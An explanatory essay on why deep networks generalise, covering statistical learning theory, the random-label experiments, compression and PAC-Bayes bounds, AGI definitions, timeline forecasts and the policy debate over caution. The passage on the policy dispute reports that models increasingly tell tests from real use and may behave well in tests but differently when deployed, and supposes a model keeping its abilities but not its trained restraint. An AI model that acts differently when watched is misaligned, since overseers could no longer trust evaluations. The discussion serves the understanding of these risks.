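# How well deep learning's generalisation is understood, how uncertain AGI timelines are, and whether this calls for caution

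## Generalisation, AGI and how the two questions are connected

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's leading AI systems. A program called a neural network adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples, without anyone writing out its rules. Generalisation is the network's success on data or tasks that were not among those examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all mental work. Researchers disagree about whether any theory reliably explains generalisation, and forecasters disagree, sometimes by decades, about when AGI will arrive. Both disagreements contribute to a policy dispute over whether to slow AI development while so much is unsettled.

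### Training a network and testing it

A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, for example, consists of layers of simple units, and every connection between units has an adjustable strength, called its weight. The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs two probabilities, one for "cat" and one for "dog". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how early layers tend to pick out edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or whole objects. The network learns these features during training, without a programmer specifying them.

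Training starts from a labelled photograph. The network gives its probabilities, and a formula, the loss, measures how bad they were. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the photograph shows a cat and the network gave "cat" 90%, the loss is about 0.11; if it gave "cat" 10%, the loss is about 2.3. The training program then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the step as

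θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L for the slope of the loss and η for the size of the step. On their account a deep learning system has four ingredients: the network's architecture, the data, the objective and this update rule. Researchers with access to a system can inspect and record all of them. What makes the result hard to explain, they argue, is complexity, since a great many weights change at once and affect one another.

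Training error is the network's average error on the photographs it trained on. Test error is its average error on photographs kept out of training. It estimates what people actually care about, which is the average error over every photograph the same source could supply. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. *NN Generalization* (Isola, 2024), an MIT lecture, illustrates the extreme bad case with a filing cabinet that stores each training photograph with its label and looks up the answer when asked. The cabinet makes no mistakes on the training photographs but cannot label a new one.

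Real networks do much better than the cabinet, though by very different amounts. Isola reproduces measurements that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Inception, a network designed for images, got every training photograph right and 85.75% of the test photographs. A plainer network with a single hidden layer also got every training photograph right, but only 50.51% of the test photographs. Fitting the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation for how well a network does on the test. Some networks must favour better solutions than others do among all those that fit. This kind of preference is called inductive bias.

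The puzzle is harder because these networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough weights to fit the training data in many ways, including by memorising it. Inception had about 1.65 million weights for 50,000 training photographs, and it could fit even randomly assigned labels. Yet when trained on the real labels, it could also classify photographs it hadn't seen.

Language models don't either, as a rough counting argument shows. Isola gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, five random lists of fruit and asked how many citrus fruits each contained. It was right every time. A filing cabinet with that success rate would need an entry for nearly every possible list, and there are more than a hundred trillion. Five trials is a tiny sample, but even if the true success rate were one in two, the cabinet would still need tens of trillions of entries for this one trivial question.

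### Data from the same source, and data from another

So far we have assumed that the new photographs come from the same source as the old ones. Researchers call such data in distribution, and data from a different source out of distribution. How a network behaves on out-of-distribution data is a separate question, although people often use the word "generalisation" for both cases.

Isola gives an example of a network that generalises perfectly in-distribution but is useless for its purpose. Suppose someone wants a cat-and-dog classifier, but the training collection contains only cats. A network can reach zero training error by answering "cat" to everything. It is also always right on new photographs from the same all-cat source, so its generalisation gap is zero, but it gets every dog wrong.

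This is because test error estimates the average error on data from a particular source, and changing the source changes the quantity being estimated. A proof that the gap is small for tourists' daylight photographs implies nothing, without further assumptions, about infrared pictures from a wildlife camera. A network might do well on both, and many networks do cope with moderate changes of this kind. But even a complete explanation of why a network does well on new data from the same source would not settle how well it does on data from a different one.

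### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that works with text, and developers make one in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict each next word or part of a word from what came before. The loss can be the same formula as for cats and dogs, with many thousands of possible labels instead of two. The pretraining loss is this loss measured on text the network has not seen. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant.

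Post-training comes next, and reinforcement learning plays a large part in it. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Earlier improvements in AI systems came mostly from larger models and more data, but during 2025 a growing share came from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before answering.

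As in the photograph example, developers can hold back some of the pretraining text and measure the loss on it, which is an in-distribution test. The example fits much less well when people use the finished system to review a contract or do a week of programming. Developers can most easily apply reinforcement learning where a machine can check the result, but people then give the model work that no machine can check. Outsiders often can't establish whether a given job is in or out of distribution, because developers publish little about their training data. Sometimes the test questions have ended up in that data, and then what looks like test error is really training error.

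The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the practical consequence the "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. A fairly mild example is that models do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data.

### What people mean by AGI

The rough definition of AGI at the start is one of many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and the companies building AI have since added their own working definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it by mental ability rather than work, as an AI that can match or exceed the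 versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. It leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

A system could meet either standard and fail the other. One that outperformed people at most paid work but could not store new long-term memories would satisfy OpenAI's wording, but could score at most 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. They gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, 57% overall and zero for that ability. A machine equal to a well-educated adult all round would meet their standard but fail OpenAI's, because it would do worse than a tax lawyer or a structural engineer at their own work.

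Some people think AGI came years ago. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sees generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas he thinks the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, because learning to predict the next word had enabled them to do things nobody trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before the companies took up the term, denies that today's machines qualify, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first. More test results might not settle this, since the two men disagree about what should count as AGI.

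The same month, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too, after the release of his company's model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), much of the confusion over whether AGI is near or already here comes from people using different definitions without saying so.

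A date for AGI therefore means nothing without a definition of AGI. The choice of definition can change the date considerably. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave much later dates for automating all occupations than for machines that outperform people at every task.

### A forecast is a spread of dates

Even with a fixed definition, a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over the date when some defined level of AI arrives, rather than a single date. This distribution is called a timeline. Its median is the date by which arrival has a 50% chance, with the other 50% covering later arrival or none at all.

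Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a question on when AGI will arrive, and its definition of AGI includes robotic skills. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours of forecasts from different groups of experts, reports that as of February 2026 the average answer gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. These odds are spread over enough years that an arrival in 2028 or in 2045 would not by itself show that the forecasters were wrong. Headlines leave out this spread when they shorten the forecast to "AGI in 2033".

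The spread is usually lopsided, because arrival can't come earlier than today but has no latest possible date. In an old snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which asks about a less demanding milestone, the median was April 2027. The 25th percentile was 15 months earlier and the 75th percentile 37 months later, and forecasters gave a 2.2% probability to dates after 2200.

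When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely single year can fall well before the median. This confused many readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later.

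Forecasts also depend on assumptions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They expect an earlier milestone, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, sometime in 2027, assuming nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. They go on to urge such a slowdown, and so hope to prevent the future they forecast.

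### Three disputes and two links

Researchers disagree about whether there is a reliable theory of generalisation. Simon and colleagues write that no unified scientific framework yet explains why or how networks learn as well as they do, but argue that one is emerging. Some researchers hold that existing mathematics already explains this, and others doubt that any theory will explain much about the large models people use.

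There is also disagreement about how informative the forecasts are. 80,000 Hours finds none of the expert groups especially reliable, and concludes that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030. Lifland and colleagues think the recent evidence supports a much more definite conclusion.

The remaining question is whether this uncertainty favours caution, and if so, what sort. One option is a pause, which would halt the training or deployment of AI systems above some stated level. Another is pacing, which would slow frontier development without halting it, for instance by tying each step to a safety milestone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed.

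Generalisation matters to the forecasting dispute because nobody can test an AI system on all mental work. Forecasters test it on some tasks and infer how it would do on the rest, which assumes that ability carries over from trained tasks to untrained ones, or eventually will. A widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used time horizons on coding tasks to forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they see a large weakness in this method because it is unclear what finite time horizon, if any, would correspond to that milestone. A model might complete month-long test tasks and still be unable to run a software project. The test results suggest that the milestone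 is close if ability carries over well, but otherwise provide little evidence about its date.

Generalisation matters to the policy dispute because the argument for caution assumes that nobody can predict how a trained system will act in circumstances its developers did not test. Some evidence supports this assumption. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that can do this may behave well in tests but differently in real use, which is a problem for anyone relying on tests. People disagree about whether the assumption holds in general, and how much caution it would justify if it did.

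A model's abilities may generalise to new situations even if its trained behaviour does not. For example, a model might apply its programming skill to entirely new work without the restraint its developers had trained. In that case, the forecasts that AGI will arrive soon and the worry about unpredictable behaviour could both be right.

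## Why the older theory of learning fails for deep networks

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that tries to prove a learning method will do well on new data from the same source as its training data. Its main results are generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on the error on new data that hold with a stated probability. Sceptics argue that these bounds are too loose to be informative for deep networks and that the usual fixes fail too. Their case rests mostly on two papers, from 2016 and 2019.

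### Why a small class of functions is safe

If someone writes down a single cat-and-dog classifier before seeing any photographs and then tests it on n of them, its error on those n will probably be close to its error on all the photographs the same source could supply. A poll of a few thousand voters is usually close to the election result for the same reason. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained network's error on its training photographs, because the training program picked the network for doing well on them, and with enough candidates to pick from, some will fit by luck.

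The standard remedy is called uniform convergence. Consider the whole class of functions that the program could have picked, and prove that training error is close to true error for every one of them at once. Then it doesn't matter which one the program picks. For any one function, the chance that the two errors differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For N functions, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most N times larger. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ gives the largest gap to expect:

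ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

With 50,000 photographs, a δ of 5% and a class of a thousand functions, the gap is at most about one percentage point. But the image network Inception has about 1.65 million weights. If each weight is a 32-bit number, the class has up to 2 to the power of 53 million members, and the formula gives a gap of at most 1,900 percentage points. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so this guarantee rules nothing out, and researchers call it "vacuous". With the same photographs, the formula guarantees a gap under ten points only if the network has no more than about 45 weights.

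Insisting on a small class leaves open which small class to choose. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in arithmetic that wraps around after 18, as a clock does after 12. An unknown function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. The obvious guess is that it leaves every number unchanged, so it would turn 0 into 0. A certain cubic formula fits the three observations equally well but turns 0 into 9. The obvious guess belongs to the class of straight-line formulas, which has 361 members. The cubic belongs to the class of cubics that share its two leading terms, which also has 361 members. Because the classes are the same size, the bound is the same for both. If the chosen class contains nothing close to the truth, training error will be high, and a small gap between training and test error then means that test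 error is high too.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting the functions in a class is crude because many settings of the weights produce the same answers, so theorists prefer to measure how flexibly the class can label examples.

The VC dimension, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of training examples that guarantees a gap below ε is

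n ≥ C · (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where C is a fixed constant. The guarantee therefore needs far more examples than the VC dimension. Deep networks are usually on the wrong side of this condition. A theorem from 2016 shows that a simple two-layer network with 2n + k weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where k is the number of values in each example. For the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights. Inception has sixteen times as many.

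Rademacher complexity is closer to something one could try out. Take the actual training photographs, throw away their labels, and toss a coin to give each one a new label of +1 or −1. Find the function in the class that agrees best with the coin tosses, and average its score over many rounds of tossing:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the coin toss for photograph xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is the function's answer, also +1 or −1. R is near 0 if no function can match coin tosses much better than chance, and 1 if some function always matches them perfectly. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, give a bound that for two-label problems works out as

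true error ≤ training error + R + 3√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 50,000 photographs, the last term is under two percentage points, so the bound depends almost entirely on R. If the networks in the class can match any sequence of coin tosses, R is 1 and the bound is again vacuous.

The older theory might still have worked for deep networks if ordinary training only ever reached well-behaved labellings, even though a large network's weights can encode almost any labelling. The class that matters would then be much smaller than the class of everything the network can represent.

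### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained standard image networks on photographs with random labels, so a dog might be labelled "aeroplane". They kept the random labels fixed throughout training and didn't change the training settings. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each network classified correctly when trained without any of the usual methods for discouraging memorisation.

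| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

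Test accuracy on random labels is necessarily at chance, but the networks fitted the random training labels surprisingly well and easily. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. On CIFAR-10, the networks also fitted images with scrambled pixels and even images of random noise. They fitted noise faster than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of cats do. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share that were random. The networks were evidently learning whatever pattern remained and memorising the rest.

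Practitioners have several devices, known as regularisation, for discouraging memorisation. Weight decay keeps the weights small, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the photographs. If these devices explained generalisation, networks should do badly without them and should be unable to memorise with them. Neither was generally true. On ImageNet with true labels, removing all three lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is a real loss but still about 600 times better than chance. With dropout and weight decay switched on, the network still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. (There was an exception: with weight decay, AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.)

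Any bound that depends only on the network's design, the training procedure and the number of examples has the same value whether the labels are true or random. With random labels Inception's gap was about 90 percentage points, so a correct bound must be at least that large. Such a bound is nearly useless for the network trained on true labels, whose gap was about 14 points, and it can't explain why these networks generalise. The same argument applies to VC dimension, to Rademacher complexity, which depends on the photographs but not their labels, and to uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the result, whatever the data.

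The experiment does not rule out bounds that use the labels, for instance through the trained network's weights. It also does not show that networks memorise when the labels are true. Zhang and colleagues first wrote that their results ruled out VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability as explanations. In a 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they wrote more cautiously that the results ruled out "several standard generalization bounds".

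The obvious next measure of complexity was the overall size of the weights, because small weights were thought to make for a simple function. Zhang and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt this. They fitted a set of handwritten digits exactly, using a method much simpler than a deep network, and got a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images, the test error halved, even though the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

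### More data, worse bounds

Over the next few years researchers proved many bounds that depend on the particular network training produces. A typical bound is the product of the sizes of the layers' weights and the distance the weights moved during training, divided by the margin (how far the network's score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one) and by the square root of the number of examples.

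Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how two of these bounds changed as the training set grew. They trained five-layer networks on between 128 and 32,768 handwritten digits, adjusting the weights after every example. Test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples. The bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further when there was more data. At those rates, the error fell about elevenfold over the whole range, while the bounds grew at least fortyfold.

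That is worse than a bound that is merely too high, which might be tightened later. But the result depends on the training settings. When the networks averaged over 32 examples before each adjustment, the bounds did shrink with more data, though only about as m^−0.23, while the error fell roughly as m^−0.44.

### A classifier that fails on its own training set in reverse

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any uniform bound could have worked. They built an example simple enough that they could prove the answer.

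Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and consists of a signal part and a noise part. The signal is the label times 2u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise is D random numbers, independent of the label, whose squares add up to about 32. D is far larger than m.

The classifier has one weight for each number in an example. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. Training starts with the weights at zero and takes a single step, which adds up all the training examples, each multiplied by its label. The signal parts then point in the same direction and add to 2mu. The noise parts add to a random mixture that contains a copy of each training example's noise.

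When the classifier is given a fresh example with the label +1, the signal contributes 2mu · 2u, which is 4. The fresh noise is unrelated to the jumble and contributes almost nothing (typically about 0.3 if D is ten thousand times m). The total is about 4, so the classifier gets this example right, as it will nearly all fresh examples.

A training example with the label +1 also gets 4 from its signal, but its noise matches its own copy in the jumble, which adds another 32, for a total of about 36. If we reverse the noise in that example by changing the sign of each of its D numbers, and leave the signal and label alone, the total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the answer is wrong. The same happens with every other training example, so a classifier that is nearly perfect on fresh data gets the whole reversed training set wrong.

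The reversed set is exactly as likely to turn up as the original, because each noise number is as likely to be positive as negative. A uniform convergence bound may set aside a fraction δ of unlucky training sets, but it has to hold for every function in the class on all the others. If δ is at most a quarter, then for at least half of all training sets, neither the set nor its reversal is set aside. A classifier trained on any of these sets has a true error of at most a tiny ε, but an error of 100% on the reversed set. The bound must be at least as large as the gap between these two errors, so it is at least 1 − ε, which is nearly vacuous.

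Making the class smaller doesn't help. Nagarajan and Kolter restricted it to the classifiers that this procedure produces from the training sets not set aside, all of which have a true error below ε. This is the smallest class that a uniform bound for this procedure could use, and it still contains the classifiers that cause the problem.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same thing in a neural network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again produces a set as likely to be drawn as the original. The network misclassified every point in the new set. Its boundary between the spheres was roughly right in most places but bulged around each training point. They conjecture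 that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but intricate on a very small one.

The proof covers particular constructed examples, and the extension to practical networks is a conjecture. Some later accounts overstate the result. Leroux and colleagues, for example, write that it proves any uniform bound over a fixed class must be vacuous in deep learning. Ebtekar and colleagues, who list both negative and positive findings since the proof, say it "remains unclear" whether explanations of this type apply to practical networks.

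### Bounds that escape

The proof only applies to two-sided bounds, which limit how far true error and training error can differ in either direction. In the example, the difference is in the harmless direction, since true error is low and error on the reversed set is high. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a bound that only limits how far true error can exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but reply that existing techniques are two-sided and hard to change. They also exclude networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. Many practical networks use it, but it can't fully explain generalisation if networks also generalise without it.

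Another way around the problem is to prove a bound for a simpler stand-in. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few weights and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this doesn't explain why the original classifier works. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2019) answer by splitting the trained classifier's generalisation gap into three parts: the stand-in's own gap, the difference between the two classifiers' true errors, and the difference between their training errors. For an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, they bound the stand-in's gap with uniform convergence and the two differences with other arguments. Defenders of existing theory rely heavily on bounds for compressed or randomised networks, which I see as related to this idea.

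Stability bounds are based on how much the trained network would change if one training example changed, rather than on a class of functions. According to *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), they too can be vacuous for large networks that fit their training data exactly.

Testing the network on photographs kept out of training is also a very simple way to get a good guarantee. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) points out that bounds from held-out data are tight even for deep networks. Inception's test error of 14.25% on 10,000 photographs puts its true error between about 12.9% and 15.6% with 95% confidence, provided nobody used those photographs to choose the network. This certifies that the network generalises, but it doesn't explain why or give a way to predict the error before training.

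*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves a more general limit on replacing the test with a formula. For overparameterised models, no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained model can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. A bound could still be accurate for ordinary photographs, but showing this would require some assumption about what ordinary photographs are like.

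### Did the two papers end the programme?

In *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Lawrence Chan (2026) writes that the random-label experiment arguably killed the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to deep networks and derive bounds that explain their behaviour in practice. He thinks Nagarajan and Kolter's paper ended what remained of it. He admits that this is "a bit of an exaggeration", because no single paper kills a field and the random-label paper left many theoretical approaches untouched. When a reader asked what the experiment would have found if theories like VC dimension had been right, Chan answered that networks would have been unable to fit the random labels, or would have needed perhaps a hundred times as many training steps.

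Some commenters replied that theorists had already abandoned the theory Chan was criticising. One called VC dimension "largely defunct" for models of interesting data and pointed to newer approaches that treat very wide networks as a limiting case and have their own accounts of what a network can learn. Chan answered that he wants more research on theory, but that any approach meant to explain much of deep learning should offer a clear new insight that the theory before 2019 lacked. He later became slightly more positive about some of this work.

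Another commenter did not think the older theory had failed so badly. A standard textbook from 2014 already explained how to divide a huge class of functions into smaller classes, rank them by complexity, and give better guarantees to functions from the simpler classes. On this view, the random-label experiment shows only that training has some built-in preference for simple functions, which theorists have yet to measure properly. This fairly answers the claim that the mathematics has nothing left to offer. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that such methods prevent overfitting only if the ranking happens to suit the problem, and the bound gives no reason to expect that it will.

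## The view that existing theory already explains generalisation

The commenter who answered Chan with a 2014 textbook was making an argument that Wilson (2025) had already defended at length in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Wilson argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail for deep networks. But other results, also decades old, depend on how simple the trained model is, whatever else the network could have represented. Wilson thinks these results explain most of the behaviour that people find mysterious. In his view, a good learner combines a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions.

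He calls this preference a soft inductive bias. The traditional alternative is a hard restriction, which makes some solutions impossible. For example, a convolutional network must treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in a photograph. A softer design would let the network treat positions differently but penalise it for doing so, and the penalty would matter less as evidence that position mattered built up.

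### A polynomial that stays simple when it can

Wilson's running example is a curve with many adjustable terms:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J

Fitting it means minimising the misfit to the data plus a penalty, the sum of γ^j · w_j² over all the terms. Because γ is greater than 1, a coefficient of a given size adds more to the penalty when it multiplies a higher power of x.

Suppose γ is 10 and the data are three points, (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The straight line y = x passes through all three, but so do y = x³ and y = x¹⁵. The penalties are 10 for the line, 1,000 for the cubic and a million billion for the last curve. The curve with the lowest penalty is a blend of such curves, but the straight line makes up 99% of it. If new data bend away from the line, the minimisation uses higher powers as much as fitting them requires.

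Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, an ordinary 15th-order polynomial and a penalised 15th-order polynomial on three problems of varying complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others on every problem and with every amount of data. A standard 2006 textbook had recommended polynomials of intermediate order, and Wilson attributes that recommendation to a penalty that treats all terms alike.

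### Benign overfitting

Wilson uses "benign overfitting" for a model that can fit pure noise perfectly but still generalises well when the data have structure. The random-label experiment made this behaviour famous in image networks. A 150th-order polynomial with the penalty behaves the same way, since it can pass through random points but still fits a sensible curve to structured data.

He also reproduces the experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs with a Gaussian process. This method starts with a probability distribution over functions, typically one that favours smooth ones, and updates it on the training data. It predicts by averaging over the functions that remain plausible. It has no layers of learned features, and it doesn't rely on gradient descent to choose among the functions that fit. The Gaussian process fitted all the training labels even when some were altered, and its test accuracy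 fell steadily as the share of altered labels rose, much as a network's does.

This is good evidence that the behaviour isn't peculiar to deep networks, but weaker evidence that overfitting is harmless, since accuracy did fall. Some theorists call overfitting "benign" only when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) reports that experiments more typically find "tempered" overfitting, in which the noise does lasting but limited damage.

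### Double descent

In double descent, test error falls as a model gets more weights, then rises, then falls again. The error peaks at about the point where the model has just enough weights to fit the training data exactly. Textbook theory predicted the first fall and the rise, so the second fall surprised many people when Belkin and colleagues publicised it in 2019. Wilson traces the effect to a 1989 physics paper.

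A linear model with two training examples shows how this can happen. Say the first example has the measurements 1 and 1 and the target 1, and the second has the measurements 1 and 1.01 and the target 1.1. With two weights, the only exact fit is −9 and 10. These weights are so large that a small change in the measurements can change the prediction a lot. A new example with the measurements 1 and 0.9 is close to the first example, but the model predicts 0 for it, while the first example's target is 1.

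If we add a third measurement, which is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, infinitely many settings of the three weights fit. The smallest is about 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If the new example's third measurement is 0, its prediction is now 0.95. The extra weight has made the model more flexible and its solution less extreme.

This only works if training produces the small weights. It does for linear models if the weights start at zero and the steps are small enough, as Lafon and Thomas (2021) prove in their tutorial *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*.

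In his demonstration, Wilson compares a linear model whose inputs are noisy copies of the target with ResNet-18, an image network, with layers of increasing width. Both show the second descent. In both, effective dimensionality, roughly the number of weights that the data determine, rises until the model can fit the training data and then falls.

### A guarantee based on file size

Wilson's formal argument rests on the countable-hypothesis bound:

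R(h) ≤ R_train(h) + Δ √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n )

Here h is the trained model, R(h) is its average error on all the data the source could supply, and R_train(h) is its average error on n independent training examples. Δ is the width of the range of possible errors on one example, which is 1 if each prediction is simply right or wrong. The guarantee fails with probability at most δ. P(h) is a weight assigned to h before the data are seen, and the weights of all possible models add up to at most 1. Logarithms are natural.

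The older formula for N functions divided the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among them, whereas this one gives each function h the share P(h)·δ. The larger a function's share, the tighter its limit. The shares still add up to no more than δ, so all the limits hold at once with a probability of at least 1 − δ. P doesn't have to be true in any sense, or even reflect which functions the training method tends to produce, but a badly chosen P makes the bound loose.

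A convenient choice is P(h) = 2^(−C), where C is the size in bits of a compressed file that stores the model. Then log 1/P(h) is about 0.69C, plus a small correction for marking where the file ends. Ideally C would be the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute that in general, but the size of any actual compressed file gives an upper limit.

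For 50,000 training photographs, a δ of 5% and a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), log 1/P(h) is about 5,550 and log 1/δ is about 3. The penalty is therefore √(5,553 / 100,000), or about 24 percentage points. If the network gets 2% of its training photographs wrong, its true error is at most about 26%.

The bound meets Zhang and colleagues' requirement that any useful measure separate networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten categories almost certainly can't be compressed below about 21,000 bytes, because the labels themselves take up that much. Its penalty is more than 100 points, so the bound correctly provides no guarantee. But the bound is also demanding, since with 50,000 photographs, a penalty under ten points requires a file of about 180 bytes, whereas Inception's uncompressed weights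 take up 6.6 million.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") relax this by bounding the average error of networks drawn from a probability distribution Q over networks that do well, rather than the error of a single network h. The term log 1/P(h) becomes KL(Q‖P), the average of log Q(h)/P(h) over draws from Q, which measures how far Q differs from the original weighting P. Suppose P treats 2^1000 networks equally and 2^900 of them fit the data equally well. Specifying one network takes 1,000 bits, but specifying only that it belongs to the group that fits well takes 100. With 50,000 photographs, that reduces the penalty from about eight points to about three, ignoring small differences between the formulas.

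Wilson cites a 2022 bound of this family that is far from vacuous. It limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

### Bounds for language models

The same approach produced the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) trained models built like GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and constrained them during training to be highly compressible. For a model with 124 million weights, they proved a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing.

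But compression made the model much worse. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for an ordinary model of the same design, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for the ordinary model was a useless 70.76 bits. Four larger compressed models, with up to 849 million weights, had slightly better bounds on loss than the smallest one, but the bounds on how often a model's first guess is wrong stayed near 96% at every size.

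Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, avoid most of the damage by counting tokens instead of documents. There are far more tokens, so each weight can take up more bits. They apply their bound to Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They use the versions trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget.

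For a model with N weights, D training tokens and b bits per weight, they define a complexity C of about (N/D) · b · log 2. Their bound is then

loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

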